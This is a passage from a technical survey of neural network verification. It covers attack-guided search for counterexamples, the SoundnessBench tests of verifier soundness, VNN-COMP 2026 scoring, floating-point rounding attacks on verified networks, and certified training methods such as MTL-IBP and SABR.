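The table gives the number of images in each group, with the average time per success in parentheses. Networks A and B classify handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and C to F classify CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255.

| Network | Proved robust | Broken by ordinary attacks | Hard instances | Broken by mixed-integer attack | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
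| B | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| C | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| E | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| F | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack always found adversarial examples for at least as many images as the mixed-integer attack did, and it was about 9 to 18 times faster on every network except the smallest. The average times exclude images on which an attack timed out, so they measure only how long successful attacks took.

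Six other attacks, including a strengthened AutoAttack, broke very few of these images. The most successful, Square, broke seven. It changes random square patches of an image and needs no gradient. Each of the six attacks took at most 12 seconds per image on average, but PGD had already failed to break these images with at least 1,000 restarts, so a little more time would probably not have changed much.

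A further test measured how much each component of BaB-Attack contributed. On network B, the larger of the two digit networks, beam search found adversarial examples for 4 images when it chose branches at random and for 6 when the verifier's bounds guided the choice. Adding diving to the guided search raised the count to 10, adding local search instead raised it to 31, and using all the components together raised it to 32. Most of the gain on this network therefore came from local search, which solves exactly in the neighborhood of near-misses, and comparatively little came from the verifier's choice of branches. The verifier's guidance mattered more on network A, where it doubled the successes from 8 to 16 and local search added the last 4.

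### What the unresolved images could be

Across networks A to F, BaB-Attack broke 88 of 3,200 hard instances (2.75%), compared with 56 for the mixed-integer attack. Breaking so few instances has only a small effect on reported robustness. For network B, the ordinary attacks and the verifier had placed true robust accuracy between 67.46% and 73.62%, and BaB-Attack lowered the upper bound to 73.30%.

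BaB-Attack broke only 3% of the images, but this does not show that nearly all of the other 3,112 are robust. Its success rate ranged from 43% of the hard instances on network A to less than 1% on D and E. Network A is small enough for an exact solver to search fairly thoroughly. On the larger networks, an hour covers a much smaller share of the patterns, and this alone may explain the low success rates. Even on images that it failed to break, BaB-Attack reached smaller margins than the ordinary attacks, so those attacks had not found the minimum.

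Two more networks in the experiment, G and H, offer some evidence from images that were later resolved. Both come from the work of Tjeng and colleagues and were trained to make proofs easy. By 2022 verifiers and attacks had improved so much that G had no hard instances left and H had one, so neither was useful for testing BaB-Attack. H is the residual network whose robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 the earlier mixed-integer solver had placed between 22.40% and 22.71%, a gap of 31 images. Zhang and colleagues proved 22.43% of images robust, with one image undecided. So three or four of the 31 images were robust, and the other 27 or 28 had adversarial examples.

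This result comes from one network, and the proportion could be reversed on another, but it shows that a timeout is not evidence of robustness. The 3,112 images are best described as unsolved, and it is unknown how many of them are robust.

A BaB-Attack search often takes minutes where a gradient attack takes seconds, so Zhang and colleagues recommend running faster attacks first and using BaB-Attack only on inputs for which those attacks find no adversarial example. They don't propose it for large vision models, which the verifiers it depends on can't handle.

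### Steering a verifier toward counterexamples

BaB-Attack gives up completeness to search deep in the tree. A verifier can stay complete and still look first where a counterexample is most likely, because changing the order of the search doesn't change what it covers. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Guo, Wan and colleagues, applied this idea in 2021 to the order in which wrong labels are checked. With ten classes, robustness means that no allowed input gets any of the nine wrong labels, which makes nine separate problems. Their method uses bounds on the scores to estimate which wrong label an attacker could reach most easily, starts with that one, and stops at the first counterexample. The easiest label to reach isn't always the runner-up on the original image. They added the method to four existing verifiers and report speedups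 of up to 218 times. On a robust input the verifier can't stop early, because it has to rule out all nine labels.

An attack can also speed up a proof. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on a verifier that merges neurons to obtain a smaller network whose behavior covers that of the original, so if the small network is safe, the original is too. A counterexample on the small network may be a product of the merging, in which case the verifier has to restore some detail and try again. CLEVEREST runs PGD on the small network before each call to the slow verifier. If PGD finds a counterexample there that fails on the original network, CLEVEREST can restore detail without making that call. On 90 problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it solved 62 within the time limit, compared with 41 for the same verifier without PGD. On the problems that both solved, the average time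 fell by 42%.

More recent work steers the splitting itself. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, which uses the score from ABONN, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues. The score is higher for parts with many splits and very negative bounds. One version of Oliva always follows the higher score. The other uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices early on and fewer later. If two branches score 0.5 and 0.3, it initially picks between them by coin toss about 82% of the time, but less than 2% of the time after 300 rounds. Different random seeds lead to different searches, and on some difficult problems repeated runs found counterexamples that ABONN had missed.

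Oliva's headline speedup of 80 times is the largest measured against its own baseline, which handles parts in the order they were created. The median speedup is about 2.2 times. The gain comes from inputs that have counterexamples, and on robust inputs Oliva is about as fast as the baseline. Oliva also solved more problems than α,β-CROWN on the three CIFAR-10 networks in the test, but the test machine, with an eight-core processor and 16 GB of memory, was poorly suited to α,β-CROWN, which is built around graphics processors.

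Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, compared the two tools again on 500 problems from the same five networks. Some of them also helped build Oliva. The table shows the combined results for all five networks and includes BMiner, the new tool that Ren and colleagues propose.

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
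| Oliva | 44 | 284 | 328 |
| α,β-CROWN | 7 | 364 | 371 |
| BMiner, faster version | 12 | 373 | 385 |

Oliva found six times as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed 80 fewer proofs. Search order can't explain all of these differences, because the tools also compute their bounds differently. Still, at least 37 of the problems α,β-CROWN left undecided had counterexamples, which is more evidence against treating a timeout as a sign of robustness.

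BMiner speeds up verification in general, not just the search for counterexamples, by skipping levels of the tree. Along a branch, the lower bound nearly always rises with each split until it turns positive and the verifier can stop. BMiner estimates where this will happen from the bounds it has already computed. If the bound is −2 at the root and −1 after four splits, it has risen by 0.25 per split, so BMiner jumps to a depth of eight and then corrects the estimate. This reduced average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN. Like the beam search of BaB-Attack, BMiner splits several neurons at once, but it later returns to the branches it skipped, so it remains complete.

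A false counterexample, an input that violates the property only in the relaxation, can also help. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses it to choose the next neuron to split. In one example, two neurons have equal influence on the margin. The first has inputs from −2 to 18 and the second from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split the first. The paper's method splits the second, because at the false counterexample the relaxation overestimates the second neuron's output by 2 and the first's by only 1.

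The method uses the slopes of the relaxation to weigh each neuron's influence. When Li and colleagues used the real network's gradient instead, the average number of branches on a deep CIFAR-10 network rose from 8 to more than 310,000. They attribute this partly to the same problem that stopped PGD on the small network, which is that the gradient through an inactive neuron is zero. This leads the method to miss neurons that matter. With the relaxation's slopes, the method needed fewer branches on the deep network than a standard rule that takes similar computation (8 against 1,699), but more on a wider network (52,884 against 33,533). A slower rule that tries several splits before choosing one needed the fewest branches on all four networks in the test.

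## SoundnessBench and rounding errors: using attacks to test verifiers

The verifier comparisons above count completed proofs, which is useful only if the proofs are correct. Running the network once on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is valid, but a false proof of robustness looks the same as a correct one.

The simplest way to test a verifier is to attack a network that it has declared robust, since a single counterexample refutes the claim. But this test is weakest for the most impressive proofs, which often concern inputs on which every attack has failed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of image transformers, and no entrant found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou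 used.

### Planting counterexamples and hiding them

Zhou and colleagues built networks with known errors. They trained 26 small networks, each with two classes and 10 to 75 input values, on 20 original inputs per network. For ten of the 20, they picked a point in the input's perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it. A verifier that declares the network robust at one of these ten inputs is wrong. The other ten have no planted error, so developers can't assume every task has a counterexample.

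Many verifiers first run an attack such as PGD, so a planted counterexample that PGD could find would end the task before the proof code ran. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues shifted every coordinate of the planted point by 98% to 100% of ε, up or down at random, which puts the point next to a random corner of the perturbation set. With 25 input values, the set has about 34 million corners, so an attack that starts from a random point rarely starts near the right one.

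The training loss has two parts. The first trains the network to misclassify the planted point, but only until the wrong label leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the error easier to find. The second is adversarial training against PGD, which removes errors elsewhere in the set. These aims conflict, and a network that had just learned to resist one perturbation often failed on earlier ones, so the training reuses perturbations from the last 300 rounds.

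Finally, Zhou and colleagues attacked each network with AutoAttack and PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 worked and were missed by both attacks. SoundnessBench thus tests verifiers by placing adversarial examples just inside the radius, the trick Tjeng and colleagues had warned about.

The table shows how many of the 206 non-robust inputs each verifier declared robust. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, encloses the network's possible outputs in zonotopes. An average pooling layer replaces each block of neighboring values with its mean.

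| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | two transformers and one network with tanh units |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none (doesn't support transformers) |
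| PyRAT | 0 | none (doesn't support transformers) |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks probably because both compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence when they share code. The bug also showed up on only two of the three pooling networks with hidden counterexamples, so a clean result on one network says little about the next. SoundnessBench has the same limitation as an attack: it can show that a verifier is unsound, but it can't show that one is sound.

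### The 2026 version

Kaulen and colleagues state that every task in the benchmark's 2025 version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid all penalties by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version also includes tasks without counterexamples. It has 60 tasks on two networks. Tools found valid counterexamples for 45 and proofs for 14, and one remains open. The table uses the results in Ladner and colleagues.

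| Tool | Counterexamples, of 45 | Proofs, of 14 | Penalized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 14 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 39 | 14 | 0 |
| n2v | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 0 |

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples only with PGD and found none, so they were hidden well enough to evade a standard attack. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 45 non-robust tasks, but its team also proposed the benchmark, and knowing how the counterexamples were hidden may have helped. The result is more reassuring for vibecheck, whose code an AI agent wrote, because it left six of the 45 tasks undecided and declared none of them robust.

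However, the robust tasks are easy. Vibecheck proved each of the 14 in under four seconds but took at least six seconds to find each counterexample. A developer could therefore guess which tasks have counterexamples from the running time alone.

Planted counterexamples also expose only bugs that lead to a wrong verdict. A different check in ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results lie within the bounds that the verifier computed.

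The small network with margin 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) shows the advantage of checking intermediate bounds. Suppose a faulty interval verifier ignores x2. At ε = 0.4, it bounds each ReLU input between −0.4 and 0.4, when the correct range is −0.8 to 0.8, and concludes that the margin is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The network is robust at this radius, and the faulty bound of 1 − 2ε equals the true minimum at every radius, so no counterexample on this network can expose the bug. Running the network at (0.4, 0.4) does expose it, because the first ReLU input is 0.8, which is outside the verifier's range.

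### What the scoring rewards

A correct answer in VNN-COMP earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, but the judges count a proof as correct unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. If other tools refute a fraction r of a verifier's claimed proofs, its average score per claim is

10(1 − r) − 150r = 10 − 160r.

This is positive as long as r is below 1/16, however many of the unrefuted claims are false.

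The rule works well only where counterexamples are easy to find. On the 2026 benchmark of image transformers, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 tasks, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, claimed 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's claims, and they may all be correct. But the proposers had removed the images that PGD could break, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, so the lack of a refutation is weak evidence that the claims are correct, as it was in 2023.

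The judges treated SoundnessBench the same way. Tools lost points for a false proof on a task with a planted counterexample only if some tool found a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using the correct answers as ground truth where these are known. This would also help with SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, which has 50 tasks with a counterexample and 50 without.

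Penalties have a limit too, because a tool's score on one benchmark can't fall below zero. On the benchmark of reworded sentences, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 that drew a penalty, for a total of −3,270 points, which counted as zero. Even so, if NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those 86 tasks and on the eight in SoundnessBench, it would have finished third overall, ahead of PyRAT, instead of fourth.

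### When a counterexample is valid only within a tolerance

Checking a counterexample takes little computation, but rounding can make the result unclear. Earlier editions of the contest accepted inputs that missed the specification by no more than a small tolerance. On the small network at ε = 0.49999, the minimum margin is 0.00002, so the network is robust. The point (0.50001, 0) has a margin of −0.00002 but lies just outside the perturbation set. With a tolerance on the input, the judges could have accepted this point as a counterexample and also accepted a proof that the network is robust.

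In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. The judges ignored the outputs that tools reported and ran each network themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the resulting outputs also met the specification exactly, the counterexample was valid and could refute other tools' proofs.

A counterexample whose outputs missed a violation by no more than 0.0001 went into a separate class, where it earned full points but couldn't refute a proof. On the small network, (0.49999, 0) falls into this class because it misses a violation by 0.00002. A tool that submits it and a tool that proves robustness both get 10 points, although only the proof is right. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because another program or processor might compute a slightly different margin.

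### Bugs and unsound proofs in the 2026 results

The contest counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together, so a penalty may mean a false proof or a real violation with a badly formatted input. The benchmark tables sometimes help distinguish the two. Five of the 13 tools in the regular track (vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright) had no penalties.

| Tool | Penalized answers | Where they occurred | Likely cause |
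|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | mainly a bug in preparing counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentences, 8 on SoundnessBench | unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentences, 4 elsewhere | unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU, all on tasks with a counterexample | unclear |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu | unclear |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation | probably false claims of robustness |
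| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU, on a task with a counterexample | unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench, on the open task | probably a rejected counterexample |

α,β-CROWN's penalty must have been for a counterexample that failed the check, because no tool found a valid counterexample that could have refuted a claimed proof of the open task.

SobolBox answered all 21 tasks of the image-generation benchmark, 12 of which have a valid counterexample. It found a counterexample in ten of those 12 and received credit for answering "unsatisfiable" on the nine other tasks, so its two penalties were for the remaining two tasks with a counterexample. SobolBox infers robustness from sampled outputs, so it most likely declared those two networks robust by mistake.

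All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties on SoundnessBench are for tasks where another tool found a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT may have produced eight false proofs, or it may have tried and failed to submit a counterexample eight times. Agate received by far the most penalties, 955, but they are almost no evidence about whether its proofs are sound.

### Rounding errors as an attack on proofs

A verifier without any bugs can still be wrong about the network that people run. Most verifiers model the network with exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1 + 0.004 − 1 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 1.004 rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 1 from 1 before adding 0.004 gives 0.004. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven digits, but a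 network adds up thousands or millions of products, so small rounding errors can accumulate.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They used networks trained against PGD on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. A binary search over brightness looks for two settings less than one ten-millionth apart, where the proof succeeds at one and fails at the other.
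2. Find a point in the perturbation set where the margin is close to its minimum. MIPVerify itself can supply this point if the attacker asks it to prove a margin slightly larger than the minimum.
3. Change that point at random by tiny amounts, without leaving the perturbation set, until rounding errors push the computed margin below zero.

The result is an adversarial example for an image that MIPVerify had verified as robust. Jia and Rinard constructed such examples for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each needed its own search because the rounding errors differ. They also found evidence that rounding was the cause. When they changed a single input value by up to a millionth, the outputs jumped around irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off, so the exact outputs would have followed a straight line.

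They also prove that suitable starting images exist for nearly every network. The minimum margin over an input's perturbation set changes continuously with the input, so if it is positive at one input and negative at another, it takes every small positive value somewhere between them. On the small network at ε = 0.4, moving the original input from (0, 0) to (c, 0) lowers the minimum margin from 0.2 to 0.2 − 2c. As c approaches 0.1 from below, the network stays robust in exact arithmetic, but the margin becomes smaller than any rounding error we choose.

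This attack needs an original input near the limit of what the verifier can prove, so it does not suggest that most certifications of test images are wrong. For an image with a large minimum margin, rounding makes no difference. The danger is greater if an attacker can choose the original image, or both the image and the network. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks for which CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gives wrong results. An attacker could use such a network to deceive a company that accepts outside models only if they pass verification.

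### Sound arithmetic and checkable proofs

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity emphasize that the interval may still miss the result the deployed network computes. In the three-digit example, a verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 0.004 and certifies that the value is positive, while a deployed network that works from left to right gets zero. The proof must therefore cover either the rounding of the program that runs the network or every order in which that program might add the numbers.

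According to Jia and Rinard, logic solvers can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but developers of neural network verifiers used inexact arithmetic for speed. Mixed-integer solvers that give exact or conservative results also existed, but they performed poorly, and as of 2020 nobody had applied them to neural networks. Some incomplete verifiers accounted for rounding in plain sums of products, but not in faster methods of computing convolutions. Jia and Rinard argue that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning can't fix the problem of rounding errors. They propose using quantized networks instead, because the low-precision arithmetic in these networks avoids floating-point rounding.

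Among current tools, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but only on ordinary processors. For larger networks, PyRAT uses graphics processors to run faster.

Checkable proofs address bugs in the verifier, because people then have to trust only a short, separate checking program instead of the whole verifier. For the small network at ε = 0.4, α,β-CROWN's method discards three parts of the square, each with a linear lower bound whose lowest value is 0.2. The checker needs only to confirm that the three parts cover the square and that each bound is valid and positive. It doesn't need to check how the verifier chose its splits or tuned its slopes, since any permitted slopes give a valid bound.

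But the proof grows with the number of parts, and a hard task can produce a huge number of them. The checker also needs exact or carefully rounded arithmetic; otherwise it may repeat the verifier's rounding errors. Zhou and colleagues add that each existing proof-producing method is tied to a particular verifier and can't test most others.

When a company keeps its network secret, outsiders cannot run a verifier on it themselves. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way for the company to convince them that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, in this case the network's weights. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Azkaban*, show that earlier systems of this kind could certify false claims, because they used fixed-point arithmetic to run methods designed for real numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic loses even more precision than ordinary floating point. Azkaban rounds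 its intervals safely at every step and is the first such system to certify robustness. It also certifies fairness up to 100 times faster than the previous best system. However, it relies on interval analysis. Unless training has made a network's intervals tight, this analysis can fail to prove a robust network robust, as it does on the small network at ε = 0.4.

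## MTL-IBP: training on a mixture of an attack and a proven bound

Interval bounds are often too loose to prove that a robust network is robust, but training can steer a network toward weights that make the bounds tight. MTL-IBP, a training method from 2023, combines an attack and an interval bound in one loss to make the network both resistant to attacks and easy to verify.

### The min-max objective and its two substitutes

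In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote robust training as one optimization problem inside another:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y), taken over all x′ in the perturbation set of x ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training input, y for its label and L for the loss. The inner problem is to find the allowed input with the highest loss, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that loss. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so the loss is highest where the margin is lowest. Solving the inner problem exactly is therefore as hard as verification, and training would require solving it again for every image each time the weights change.

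Adversarial training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the point where an attack such as PGD stops, which can't exceed the true maximum. Certified training instead computes the loss from a proven lower bound on the margin, usually an interval bound. Because the loss rises as the margin falls, this value can't be less than the true maximum.

PGD training and interval training produce very different networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) used each method to train the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The PGD-trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under attack, but the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The interval-trained network had an attacked accuracy of 56.10% and a certified accuracy of 55.99%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 percentage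 points. But it classified only 67.49% of unaltered images correctly, fewer than the PGD-trained network did under attack.

### Mixing the two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed to train on a weighted average of the two values:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · interval loss.

The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. The method is adversarial training when α is 0 and interval training when α is 1. MTL stands for multi-task learning, because the formula treats resisting attacks and being provably robust as two tasks.

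A variant of the small network shows what the interval loss adds. Let its margin be

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1 + c·x2) − ReLU(x1 − c·x2),

where c is a weight that training can change. With c = 1 this is the original network. For any c between 0 and 1, the true minimum at ε = 0.4 is 0.2, and we assume that the attack finds it. The interval bound is 1 − 0.8·(1 + c), which does depend on c.

| c | True minimum margin | Interval bound | Attack loss | Interval loss | Mixture, α = 0.5 |
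|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.598 | 1.037 | 0.818 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.598 | 0.798 | 0.698 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The attack loss is the same in every row, so adversarial training does not push c up or down. The mixture falls as c shrinks, and once c is below 0.25, the interval bound is positive and proves the network robust. Shrinking c makes the network easier to verify without making it more robust.

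The change can also reduce accuracy. At c = 0 the network ignores x2, which might be needed to classify other inputs. The losses on those inputs would then increase c again, and the mixing weight helps determine its final value.

### SABR, CC-IBP and other routes

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR a year earlier. SABR shrinks the region instead of averaging losses. It runs PGD, places a small box around the point PGD finds, moves the box if needed to keep it inside the perturbation set, and computes interval bounds for that box alone. SABR becomes adversarial training when the box has zero size and interval training when the box is as large as the perturbation set.

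Suppose PGD stops at (0.4, 0) on the original small network, and the box is half as wide as the square. SABR centers the box at (0.2, 0), so x1 runs from 0 to 0.4 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2. Each ReLU then outputs at most 0.6, and the lowest margin these outputs allow is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. This is halfway between the margin of 0.2 at the attack point and the interval bound of −0.6 for the full square. The box leaves out most of the square, so −0.2 isn't a proven bound for all of it. That is acceptable in training because a verifier checks the finished network.

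CC-IBP, also from De Palma and colleagues, averages the margins before computing the loss. With equal weights, the averaged margin is also (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.798, compared with 0.818 for MTL-IBP. For the same α, the CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if increasing one parameter raises the loss continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR all meet this definition.

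*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBP-R, an earlier method that doesn't extend all the way to interval training. IBP-R trains on attacks from a region larger than the perturbation set and adds a penalty for the area of each unstable ReLU's triangle relaxation. It doesn't apply the penalty to images on which the attack succeeds, because a tight relaxation doesn't help when there is no robustness to prove.

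### Why a value between the ends can win

Interval training makes the bounds tight enough for intervals alone to prove robustness. This is tighter than a modern branch-and-bound verifier needs, since it can start from looser bounds and split the problem into subproblems. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that interval training tightened the bounds far more than robustness generally requires, while PGD training hardly tightened them at all.

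Shrinking the box in SABR relaxes this demand quickly. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. They also proved that if a ReLU layer's inputs are more often negative than positive, its average output range grows more than proportionally with its input range, so halving the input range more than halves the average output range.

Replacing the intervals with a tighter relaxation, such as CROWN's, has given worse networks in practice. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a loss that is harder to optimize.

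De Palma and colleagues tested whether the mixture works well because it comes closer to the true worst loss, which the attack underestimates and the bound overestimates. To estimate the worst loss more accurately, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each rival class. The networks with the best balance of standard and robust performance weren't the ones whose training loss came closest to this estimate. Their training losses were above it at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is more conclusive because the estimate is an upper bound, so a training loss above it is also above the true worst loss.

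The best mixing weight α depends on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, it was between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 but about 0.5 at 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective and training has to produce tighter bounds. As α rises, standard accuracy falls steadily, while certified accuracy can rise and then fall.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same code, training schedule and verifier, and tuned each method's settings. The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

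| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, as published | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| Interval training, retuned | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR, as published | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| SABR, retuned | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP, as published | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 |
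| MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

At the two smaller radii, MTL-IBP keeps most of its lead over interval training in certified accuracy. The lead shrinks from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 8.2 to 7.9 on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the lead is only 0.13 points, although MTL-IBP's standard accuracy is still almost six points higher. The best certified accuracy at that radius, 40.39%, comes from SortNet, a network designed to limit how fast its output can change with its input.

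MTL-IBP's advantage over SABR is less certain. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on TinyImageNet, it performed about as well as their own methods. The MTL-IBP formula also wasn't entirely new. Fan and Li had used it in 2021 with α = 0.5 as a baseline in a more complicated training procedure, and interval bounds certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. With the same α, De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61%. They link the gap to their own use of specialized initialization and regularization, and to similarities between Fan and Li's procedure and COLT, an older method that does poorly at this radius.

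Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing single networks is misleading, because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran an automatic search with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark and kept the networks that no other network from the same method beat on both measures. Nearly all the earlier published results were worse on both measures than some network the search found. For example, SABR's standard and certified accuracy each rose by more than one point at 2/255.

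On TinyImageNet, SABR was best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, each of the four methods in the main comparison, including plain interval training from 2018, produced some of the best networks. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

Like much earlier work, they chose their settings using the test images. When they used separate validation images instead, the networks did worse on the test set for every method. They take this as evidence that published figures substantially overstate performance on new images. However, some of the drop could come from training on fewer images, because they held out a fifth of the training set for validation.

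### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, so recent work uses them as teachers in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that penalizes differences between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's. Like the CC-IBP loss, this term combines one part from an attack with another from interval bounds, using the same α.

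*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which keeps the interval loss of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss with one that trains the network, called the student, to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that a teacher network gives the unaltered one. The ordinary loss always falls as the margin grows, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and the only rival 0.2, the student's target margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

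The table again gives standard and certified accuracy. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-Dist are means of six runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

CC-Dist improved standard accuracy on all three benchmarks by more than the variation between runs. Certified accuracy also rose on two of them, but at 8/255 the difference was within that variation. The teacher has to be robust itself, and copying it on attacked images matters. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval loss and trained a student to copy its teacher only on unaltered images, the student's accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student that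 copied the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62%.

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT achieves up to 5.4 points higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist when both use the same teacher and settings. But that test used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's own result. Compared with De Palma's result, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than one point higher, and its standard accuracy is more than two points lower.

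### Networks that take longer to verify than to train

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 contains six MTL-IBP networks from Konstantin Kaulen, who also led the tuning study. Ladner and colleagues report each network's accuracy and the share of 10,000 test images on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds. CNN-7 is the usual seven-layer network.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
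|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
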